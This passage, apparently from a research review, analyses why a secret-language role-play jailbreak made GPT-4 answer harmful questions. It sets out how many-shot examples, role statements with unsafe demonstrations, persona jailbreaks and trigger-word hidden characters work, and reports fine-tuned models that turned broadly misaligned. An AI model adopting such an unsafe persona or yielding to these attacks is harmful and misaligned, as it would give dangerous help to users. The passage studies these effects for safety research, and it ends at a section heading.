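Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author. So the network had learned to represent the author without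 being told to, and the representation affected its output. A persona shift in a chat model would likewise require a representation of the persona that affects what the model generates.

Shanahan and colleagues applied a similar idea to dialogue. A base model becomes a chatbot when given a preamble describing the chatbot's role, followed by a sample conversation. Drawing on an online essay from 2022, they argue that the model then maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the player never chose an object and only makes sure that each answer agrees with the earlier ones. If the user asks for the final answer again, the object may be different.

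The secret-language prompt combines a description of the speaker with sample dialogue, as does Shanahan and colleagues' recipe for a chatbot. They argue that when a jailbroken chatbot becomes abusive, the abuse shows that the base model can produce disagreeable characters, which is unsurprising given what people write. They warn against concluding that this reveals the model's true self, because in their view the model has none.

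Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing base models. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to models that developers have trained as assistants. It has four steps:

1. Pre-training teaches a model many characters. This leaves it with a range of guesses about the Assistant in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training acts as evidence about the Assistant. Each example strengthens the guesses that would have predicted the approved answer and weakens the others.
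3. A range of possible Assistants remains, some much more probable than others, and the text of a conversation can still shift the balance between them.
4. The resulting character largely determines how the model behaves. To predict what the model will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

Jailbreaks act at the third step. Some fill the prompt with a very large number of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as giving the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

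The persona explanation depends on the role statement as well as the three examples, which are not overwhelming evidence on their own. Post-training gave GPT-4 a great deal of evidence about how the Assistant behaves in ordinary chats, so three bad answers barely change its predictions of that behavior. But the role statement describes an unusual speaker, about whom there is much less evidence, so three bad answers could change its predictions a lot.

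The arithmetic of evidence can produce the observed pattern. In Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times k_{\text{role}} \times k_{\text{demos}}$$

GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers to English questions about crime can be treated as the probability of an unsafe character. If the odds start at 0.00013, the model gives about one unsafe answer in 7,700, which a test with 199 questions would almost certainly miss. Multiplying the odds by 240 for the role statement gives a rate of 3.0%, and multiplying them by 78 for the demonstrations gives 1.0%. Applying both multipliers raises the odds to about 2.43, or a rate of 70.9%. These three rates match those Yuan and colleagues measured, but the multipliers were fitted to them. Like a refusal threshold, this calculation would also work for any two influences, whether or not a character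 is involved.

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, made a bolder claim, that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.) Nardo argues that describing a polite, honest, harmless character takes a lot of information, but that reversing the description takes very little once a model has it. Nardo also conjectured that the change tends to be permanent, since a villain can pretend to be polite but a polite character has no reason to turn nasty. The secret-language experiment can't test whether the change lasts, because each question got only one answer. The wiki entry *waluigi effect* counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect, which seems too broad, since in some cases a model may simply have read some Base64. The persona explanation requires only that GPT-4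 has learned some unsafe characters and can take on one of them, so it doesn't depend on these claims.

### How much the persona model leaves out

Marks and colleagues accept that some jailbreaks work without changing the character. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it's hard to see why gibberish would be evidence that the Assistant is wicked. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit bugs in the network that spoil its portrayal of the Assistant, which they compare to getting a story's author drunk. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any jailbreak that doesn't look like a change of character can be attributed to a bug.

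Refusal doesn't seem to belong only to the Assistant, which is a bigger problem for the persona explanation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no user and no Assistant in it. The model changed the subject every time. If only the Assistant refused, the model should have continued the document. They also cite research that found a small number of internal features only in post-trained models, some of them related to refusal. Post-training may therefore build some refusal into the network that switching characters would not remove, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything else the model writes. Marks and colleagues consider both possibilities and don't choose between them.

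They also leave open what selects the character. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and hides them behind the Assistant character. At the other, it is a neutral simulator and only its characters have aims. In between, post-training might create a simple switch that picks a character to suit the situation. A secret-language prompt could then trigger the switch without any character deciding to be unsafe.

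In a shorter statement of the theory, Marks and colleagues are confident that it captures an important part of how assistants behave, but they don't know how complete it is or whether it will still hold as developers do more post-training. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, and their impression was that the theory predicted behaviour as well as before.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions that follow from the plainest version of each explanation. Its last row gives the results for GPT-4 in English.

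| Explanation | Role statement without demonstrations | Language renamed "English" | Harm beyond the question | Internal harm signal | Model held in Assistant character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cipher | Many unsafe answers | Effect disappears | None | Weak | Little change |
| Mismatched generalisation | Some unsafe answers | Effect disappears | None in particular | Weak, or intact but without a refusal | Little change |
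| Competing objectives | Few unsafe answers | Little change | Only what the instructions call for | Intact | Little change |
| Imitation | No unsafe answers | Little change | Only harm like that in the examples | Intact | Little change |
| Persona shift | Few unsafe answers | Effect disappears | Hostile tone, bad answers to unrelated questions | Intact | Refusals return |
| **Result** | 3.0% unsafe | 1.0% unsafe, down from 70.9% | Hostile replies, but after hostile examples | Not measured | Not tested |

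"Harm beyond the question" means harm that the user didn't ask for. A model that has merely stopped refusing should answer a question about picking locks without adding any other harm. A malicious character might also insult the user, or give bad advice in response to a harmless question about houseplants. GPT-4 mocked people who had asked harmless questions, but the hostile demonstrations it was given could also explain that.

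Researchers can use the harmfulness direction to measure whether a model registers a request as harmful, separately from whether it refuses. This signal should be weak if GPT-4 had enciphered the question in some private way, or if its recognition of harm didn't extend to coded conversations. A model that had adopted an unsafe persona could still recognize the request as harmful. An intact signal would count against the cipher explanation, but it would fit a persona shift, competing objectives and imitation equally well.

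The test in the last column would not be decisive on its own. In *The Assistant Axis*, researchers kept models' activations within a fixed range along a direction that measures closeness to the default Assistant, and this made the models more stable against persona-based jailbreaks. But the Assistant is a character that refuses, so pushing a model towards it might restore refusals even if the jailbreak had never moved the model away. Researchers would also want to check that the prompt had moved the model in the first place. The test could also miss a real shift. If the prompt persuades the model that the Assistant itself complies with everything, as Marks and colleagues say of jailbreaks with many examples, the model might stay quite close to its usual place on the axis.

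### Applying the published controls

The role statement alone had almost no effect, which is evidence against the internal cipher explanation. An instruction to think step by step can work without examples, and if naming a code worked the same way, GPT-4 should not have needed unsafe demonstrations. Harmless demonstrations should have been as effective as unsafe ones at getting GPT-4 to use its private code, but with them it gave hardly any unsafe answers. If only unsafe examples activate the code, then the examples account for the unsafe answers and the code explains very little.

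Mismatched generalisation also has difficulty explaining the results with harmless demonstrations. A conversation about cookery in a fictional code is presumably unusual too, yet the model still refused a harmful question at the end of it. Mismatched generalisation can still account for this if the unsafe answers are part of what makes the prompt unfamiliar, which is reasonable but was not obvious in advance.

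Renaming the language eliminated the effect, even though the examples and nearly all the instructions stayed the same. Imitation and competing objectives do not easily explain this result. Yuan and colleagues took it as confirmation of their cipher hypothesis, but mismatched generalisation and persona shift predict the same drop. The test therefore rules out simple copying but does not favour the cipher hypothesis over these two alternatives.

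The imitation and competing-objectives explanations are both in difficulty, but both can be defended. On the imitation account, GPT-4 already knows English and doesn't need to learn it from three examples, but it has only those examples to go on when the code is undefined. On the competing-objectives account, GPT-4 can refuse in English and still fully obey an instruction to communicate in English, whereas the only examples of obedience under the code are unsafe answers. Neither defense is unreasonable, and both explain why harmless demonstrations produce harmless answers.

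Four explanations remain in some form: mismatched generalisation, with both parts of the prompt counting as unfamiliar; competing objectives, with the code as the task; imitation, with the code as the reason to imitate; and persona shift. Under all four, the role statement weakens GPT-4's usual behaviour and the demonstrations push it towards unsafe answers. They differ over what happens between the prompt and the answer, which an unsafety rate doesn't measure. Even the missing control, with a beekeeper in place of a code speaker, would only partly distinguish them, because a beekeeper who explains burglary is both a new character and an unusual prompt.

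Comparing models gives a few hints but doesn't settle the question either. Claude v1.3 refused every request in every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It even refused a harmless question placed inside a role-play attack. But it complied with 38% of the requests in Base64, so its resistance to role play didn't extend to encoded requests. If the secret-language prompt works as role play does, such training should help against it. Claude 2, the successor to Claude v1.3, did resist the prompt. But it also gave no unsafe answers when Yuan and colleagues wrote to it in ASCII codes, which it could read, so its resistance may have had nothing to do with role play.

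The results for the two OpenAI models suggest the opposite. The most successful role-play prompt in *Jailbroken* worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4, while Base64 worked on 3% and 34%. In the original English test, the secret-language prompt also worked much better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, so in this respect it resembled an encoding more than a role-play attack. This is weak evidence, since the questions and model versions differed between the studies, and the 2024 re-run reversed the order of the two models.

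### Explanations that can be true together

Some of these explanations may describe the same event at different levels. In the competing-objectives explanation, GPT-4's objective of following instructions overrides its objective of refusing, but the explanation doesn't specify how. Persona shift could be the mechanism, if GPT-4 follows the instructions by enacting the character they describe and that character doesn't refuse.

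Mismatched generalisation and persona shift could just as easily both be true. Post-training consists mostly of ordinary dialogues between a user and an Assistant, so the Assistant's character may be stable in those and much less stable elsewhere. In that case, the persona shifts because the Assistant's character fails to generalise.

Imitation and persona shift are even harder to tell apart. Shanahan and colleagues hold that models can role-play because they continue patterns, and in the persona selection model, examples are evidence about who is speaking. The practical difference is that a persona shift should spread the behaviour beyond the kind of harm in the examples.

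Even if a model's persona measurably changes, that change might not cause the unsafe answer. The model could start an unsafe answer for some other reason and then adopt a nastier persona because the answer already sounded nasty. To rule this out, researchers would have to detect the change before the first word of the answer, then show that reversing it restores the refusal while an equally large change in an unrelated direction does not.

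## Do trained models contain a latent unsafe persona?

If a secret-language prompt brings out an unsafe character, the model must already have learned that character. The best evidence that models contain anything like this comes from training research in which a small amount of bad data changed models' behaviour far more widely than one would expect from the data.

### One bad habit, many bad answers

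In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a chat model, training it further on a small, specialised set of requests for computer code, each answered with code that had security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to argue for enslaving humans in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave broadly.

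Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect from bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They tested the models on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a question about earning money quickly by suggesting serious crimes. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

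Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment isn't just a loss of safety training. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, using only scores for its answers, with higher scores for bad advice. Unlike a villain's written answers, scores contain almost no information about how villains talk, yet this training also produced broad misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that it may have drawn on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes named a different character that it was playing, and some of the names came from well-known role-play jailbreaks.

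The effect is less dependable than these examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Wang and colleagues undid the misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code, which looks like a return to the model's old character. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similarly quick recovery in its own models, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers.

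### Splitting activations into features

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside GPT-4o. Subtracting averages, as in the work on refusal, gives one direction for a property that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without anyone specifying what they should represent. It rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few of them:

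$$x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. If it may use only one feature, it has to choose the third. Limiting the number of active features tends to produce features that stand for something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone, but doesn't guarantee it.

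OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features and could use 64 of them for each token. OpenAI trained it on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model while that model processed pre-training documents. The features therefore existed before the bad advice and before GPT-4o became an assistant.

To find the relevant ones, Wang and colleagues measured each feature's average activation on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning:

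$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\text{before}}$$

They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the original GPT-4o with each in turn. They then took the 40 that produced the most misalignment, adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and narrowed the set to ten.

The strongest of the ten was a feature they named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The change in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Its activation also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though those models still scored 0% for misalignment.

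Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why training on bad advice would strengthen such a feature. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset, and worse at predicting nearly all the correct ones. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction, so strengthening this existing persona is an easy way to learn the bad advice, but it also brings out the persona's other behaviors.

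### Persona jailbreaks activate the feature

The researchers based the feature's name on the texts that activated it most. Among web documents, these were mostly quotations from morally dubious people, including wartime airmen joking about their attacks. Among real chatbot conversations, they were jailbreak prompts, jailbroken answers and passages that users themselves had called offensive.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the feature responded to jailbreaks in general or particularly to those that use a persona. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had o3-mini pick out the prompts that described a rule-breaking character in detail. The feature's peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The second score means that a randomly chosen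 persona jailbreak activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This is the most direct link between a feature that causes misbehaviour and the prompts that people use to provoke it. But the test classified prompts regardless of whether they worked, so it only shows that the feature responds to persona jailbreaks. A model could represent a villain in the prompt without playing one. To show that the feature makes a jailbreak succeed, researchers would have to suppress the feature while the jailbreak is in the prompt and see whether the model starts refusing again.

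The role statement in the secret-language prompt describes an expert in a code, who doesn't sound villainous, so the prompt might not meet o3-mini's standard for a persona jailbreak. The unsafe demonstrations could still activate the feature, since it also responds to offensive text.

### Several features, and questionable names

Wang and colleagues found a collection of features rather than a single character. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, and others to fiction, understatement or scathing reviews. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a satire feature did. Each bad dataset produced a different mixture of faults, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

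Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen did a similar search in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes features for fictional villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. One feature in Llama responded most to jailbreaks that ask for an evil alter ego, and steering with it produced a character eager for destruction. Removing ten such features from one layer of each model made misaligned answers much rarer but did not eliminate them. Arditi and Chen were surprised that the same features had also increased, though by less, in a model trained on good advice.

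A feature's name is an interpretation, usually written by a language model that has been shown the text that activates the feature most strongly. One of the Llama features activates on jailbreaks that ask the assistant to behave as its own opposite, but also on ordinary text about opposites and antonyms, so "jailbreak feature" would be too narrow a name. The name "toxic persona" is better supported, because Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence, including the effects of steering. But that evidence would also fit a feature for hostile speech in general, which villains often use.

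Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, carried out a larger search in four open models. For each subject, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on bad advice and another on good advice, then compared the two, so that changes due to the subject itself would cancel out. Bad training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity. Most of the features that changed had nothing obvious to do with safety, however. The researchers chose about 30 promising ones per model and steered with each:

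| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Name of the strongest | Misaligned answers, steering | Misaligned answers, bad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

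The steering figures are the highest rates of misaligned answers with at most 10% incoherent answers, and the last column gives the highest rate from training on any of three bad datasets. In Gemma 3, steering with one feature produced a higher rate than training on thousands of bad examples. The effect depended on the choice of feature. In each of the other three models, the researchers steered with 50 random features from among those that training had changed most, and these averaged 0.2% misaligned answers or less.

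So the models contain directions that can produce coherent malicious text, but Gemma 3 was the only one whose strongest direction was plainly a jailbreak persona. Propaganda and moralising about gender, though unpleasant, don't suggest the same persona.

Even if steering with a feature produces bad behaviour, that feature may not be responsible for the behaviour in a particular case. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, suppressing the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably realign models that bad training had misaligned. Vetter and colleagues sometimes had more success by strengthening what training had weakened. Adding a feature for the assistant's statements about its own role to a Llama model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

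### Villains on the web

To look for the kinds of pre-training text that might have produced these features, Vetter and colleagues ran the four models on a million web documents and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces on many subjects. This fits the persona selection model, which predicts that a model learns nasty characters from texts that contain them. But the models' developers have not published their training data, so the researchers used a public collection as a stand-in. Their ranking also can't show that any of these documents created a feature.

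The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found, using each document as the answer to a matching question written by a language model. This barely produced coherent misalignment: the highest rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32.1% of the time. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned answers and 9.6% incoherent ones. New pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% misaligned answers. The villainous content therefore made a difference only when a language model had turned it into an assistant's answers to a user. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of this format from that of the language model's wording.

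Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. If so, a story about a villain should affect a model much less than examples in which the assistant behaves like one. The demonstrations in the secret-language prompt show the assistant behaving this way.

### Prompts that match a trained character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues tried to connect trained characters directly to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on ordinary questions about health, careers and cars, with answers GPT-5 had written in one of three characters: an evil assistant, a flatterer, or someone who confidently makes things up. They then put 100 malicious requests into prompts worded to suit the character. They describe these prompts as free of role-play keywords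 and disguise. They counted a response as a success only if it contained usable harmful instructions.

| Model | Evil | Flatterer | Fabulist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before character training | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before character training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after | 81% | 45% | 81% |

Su and colleagues conclude that a prompt can activate a character without mentioning it. In another experiment, they trained models to take on a character only when a trigger word was present. With the trigger and a matching prompt, 44% to 95% of attacks succeeded. Without the trigger, the models refused at least 92% of the time, so a character can stay hidden in ordinary use.

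The flatterer and the fabulist are not malicious. Any character that cares less about safety than the Assistant might serve as the unsafe persona, and a search for malicious characters could miss it.

For the secret-language prompt, however, the rows before character training are more relevant, because as far as anyone knows, nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4 to have an evil character. These prompts almost never worked on models without that training. The experiment shows that a prompt can reach a character that researchers have recently trained into a model, but not that it can reach one left over from pre-training.

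The internal evidence is also weaker than it looks. Successful jailbreaks had higher activations along a direction for evil than failed direct requests did. But the researchers averaged the activations over the response, and a harmful answer would probably score higher on that direction than a refusal, whatever led the model to give it. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a less artificial case of hidden misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and examples of good assistant behaviour, passed the standard tests. It gave misaligned answers when the prompt described it as a coding assistant, because this resembled the setting of the insecure code examples. Here too, the prompt triggered misbehaviour that fine-tuning had introduced.

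### A few bad examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can produce broad misbehaviour without any fine-tuning, which makes them the closest parallel to the secret-language prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight examples of reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, and then asked 64 mostly unrelated questions. About 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% when the same advice appeared as documents to consult.

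The misbehaviour spread well beyond the examples. On the 35 questions furthest from money, physical danger and similar subjects, Gemini still gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sporting ones. For instance, it told a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off friends and family. A persona shift would explain this spread, but simple copying would not. Few examples were needed, since in one series of tests two demonstrations worked about as well as eight, and 64 worked much less well.

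Liu and colleagues also separated the harmful content from the invitation to imitate it. They presented harmful or safe advice as documents, with or without an instruction to continue its style and attitude. These are the rates of misaligned answers for financial advice:

| | No instruction to continue | Instruction to continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe advice** | 0% | 0% |
| **Harmful advice** | 0% | 54.3% |

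The pattern is much like GPT-4's under the secret-language prompt, where the unsafe demonstrations also worked only with something else in the prompt. The role statement may have had the same effect as the instruction here, by leading GPT-4 to treat the examples as a way of speaking to adopt. But the two experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked harmless questions, so Gemini never had to overcome a refusal, which may be why question-and-answer demonstrations were enough for Gemini but not for GPT-4.

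A description of a reckless character, with no examples, also produced misaligned answers. In the financial version, it did so 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations in the same experiment. Gemini could evidently reach similar behaviour through a description or through examples, as one would expect if both specify a character. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also predict much of this, since following harmful examples leads to harmful answers.

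Grok 4.1 continued the financial pattern 35.2% of the time when the bad answers appeared as its own earlier replies, but only 1.0% of the time when they appeared as output from a software tool. The source made little difference for Gemini. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test with 32 answers per condition. So even if every large model has learned some unsafe characters, a few examples are not enough to bring those characters out in every model.

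Liu and colleagues looked for a cause of the misalignment inside an open model, gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction that was especially active when harmful advice came with an instruction to continue it. Subtracting this direction lowered misalignment from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but subtracting unrelated directions had similar effects, and adding the direction did not cause misalignment. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that the examples work by activating a persona.

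### Whether training and prompts reach the same persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a model with emergent misalignment is not simply playing an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \cos(x, \mu)$$

Here $x$ is the activation for the test prompt, $\mu$ is the average for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. After training on insecure code, models gave more evil answers to prompts near the training prompts than to distant ones. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.75. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation was −0.08, and when they showed them eight evil demonstrations, it was +0.43. *What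 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues have a good case that the two kinds of misbehaviour differ, but their comparison isn't quite fair. They measured every distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen, so there was little reason to expect those models' behaviour to fade with distance from it. The averages also combine very different results. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in one model, about the same as after training, and +0.69 in another. Training might still strengthen the same character that a prompt elicits, but most strongly on inputs that resemble the training data.

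Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. They took a model misaligned by training on bad medical advice and removed the direction that distinguished its misaligned answers, which lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had amplified the same persona, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

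*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found more order than that result might suggest. In it, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter, and compared how often they did so on the training subject and on other subjects. The two rates followed roughly the same line across models:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

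$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each pair of subjects. If $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, a model that was unsafe on 84% of medical questions would be unsafe on about 31% of home repair questions. If it were unsafe on 98% of medical questions, the home repair rate would be about 50%.

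This regularity fits the idea that different models learn similar personas from similar text, though the study defines "persona" purely by behaviour. Flattery spread almost completely, appearing at about the same rate on every subject, as we would expect if training had switched on a general flattering persona. Unsafe advice usually spread less, either because the unsafe persona was more tied to its subject or because some subjects offer fewer chances to give dangerous advice.

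Mukherjee and colleagues also compared training with steering at different layers. Training only the last few layers taught a model to give unsafe medical advice but limited how far the unsafe behaviour spread to other subjects. Training earlier layers generally let it spread more. Steering produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, with no consistent trend across layers in how far the behaviour spread. Finding a layer where a direction produces unsafe behaviour therefore doesn't explain how training made that behaviour general, and there is no obvious reason it should explain how a prompt does so.

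Researchers could fairly easily test whether the role statement in the secret-language prompt activates the toxic persona feature. They could record the feature just before the first word of the answer, once with the full prompt and once with the language renamed English. Both versions contain the same offensive examples, so a higher reading with the full prompt would have to come from the role statement. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for GPT-4 or any other model.

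## Does leaving the assistant character make a model unsafe?

Leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely, but not inevitable. The risk depends largely on which character the model adopts instead and how it got there. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o responds to one kind of bad character, but a character who speaks a secret code is not necessarily malicious. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general measure of how far a model has moved from its default character, regardless of which character it has adopted, for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

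### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, including editors, jesters, oracles and ghosts. Claude also wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers collected another 1,200 from each tested model in its normal state.

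A language model then sorted the answers into those that played the role fully, those that played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it at all. The researchers averaged the activations at the model's middle layer over all the tokens in a group of answers. This average is a role vector, the typical activation when the model plays, say, an oracle. They computed separate vectors for full and partial role play, which gave each model between 377 and 463 vectors.

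To find the main ways in which these vectors differ, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis. It subtracts the average vector and looks for the direction along which the rest are most spread out:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big(u\cdot(r_i-\bar r)\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is a role vector, $\bar r$ is the average of the role vectors, and $u$ is a vector of length 1. Suppose that after subtracting $\bar r$, three roles lie at (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (0, −2). The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 32 and the squared vertical coordinates to 6, and no slanted direction gives more than 32. The first component is therefore horizontal and accounts for 32/38, or 84%, of the variation. The second is the direction with the most variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

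In all three models, the first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles' positions were similar across the models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the normal Assistant was 0.03 from one end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. So the biggest difference between characters inside these models seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

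The Assistant Axis comes from a simpler calculation, the same kind of subtraction that gives the refusal direction:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{default}} - \bar r_{\text{full}}$$

The axis is the average activation for normal answers minus the average of the role vectors for full role play. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the first component can represent something different in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest.

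The role average includes kind characters as well as cruel ones, so the axis measures something like role play in general. A low position on it doesn't mean the character is wicked.

Part of this structure exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma, the first component was nearly identical. They also steered base models along the axis while the models completed sentences about their own job. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned, as the persona selection model would predict.

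### Playing a harmful character on request

Lu and colleagues took their attacks from a collection by Rusheb Shah and colleagues, in which the prompt tells the model to be someone likely to go along with a certain kind of harm. They sampled 1,100 combinations of a character and a question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the questions without the characters. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers.

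The gap is huge, but a drop in refusals doesn't explain all of it, because some of the questions are harmless on their own. One is about how to reduce overhead costs, and only the role, a business owner who evades tax, invites a harmful answer. A model that answers this question sensibly without the role hasn't refused anything, so the harm in such cases comes more from the character than from the model becoming less likely to refuse.

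Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. In some cases the models refused slightly more often, but mostly they still engaged with the question and gave a harmless reply, such as suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage. Steering away from the Assistant increased harmful answers only slightly, and strong steering in that direction damaged the text.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, got a similar result with Qwen 3 32B. They rebuilt the English axis from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and its cosine similarity with the original was 0.964. They then tested one well-known jailbreak that asks for a harmful character, in nine languages with 315 requests in each. The model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests without steering, 22.9% when steered towards the Assistant,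 and 57.7% when steered away.

The axis also affects who a model presents itself as. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as economist and debugger. The models usually played these roles while still identifying as an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen gave its birthplace as São Paulo while playing an economist, and Gemma tended to present itself as something inhuman. Strong steering led both Gemma and Llama to produce mystical, theatrical prose. The axis therefore seems to control more than refusal, since there is nothing to refuse in a question about a name or birthplace.

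### Keeping activations within range

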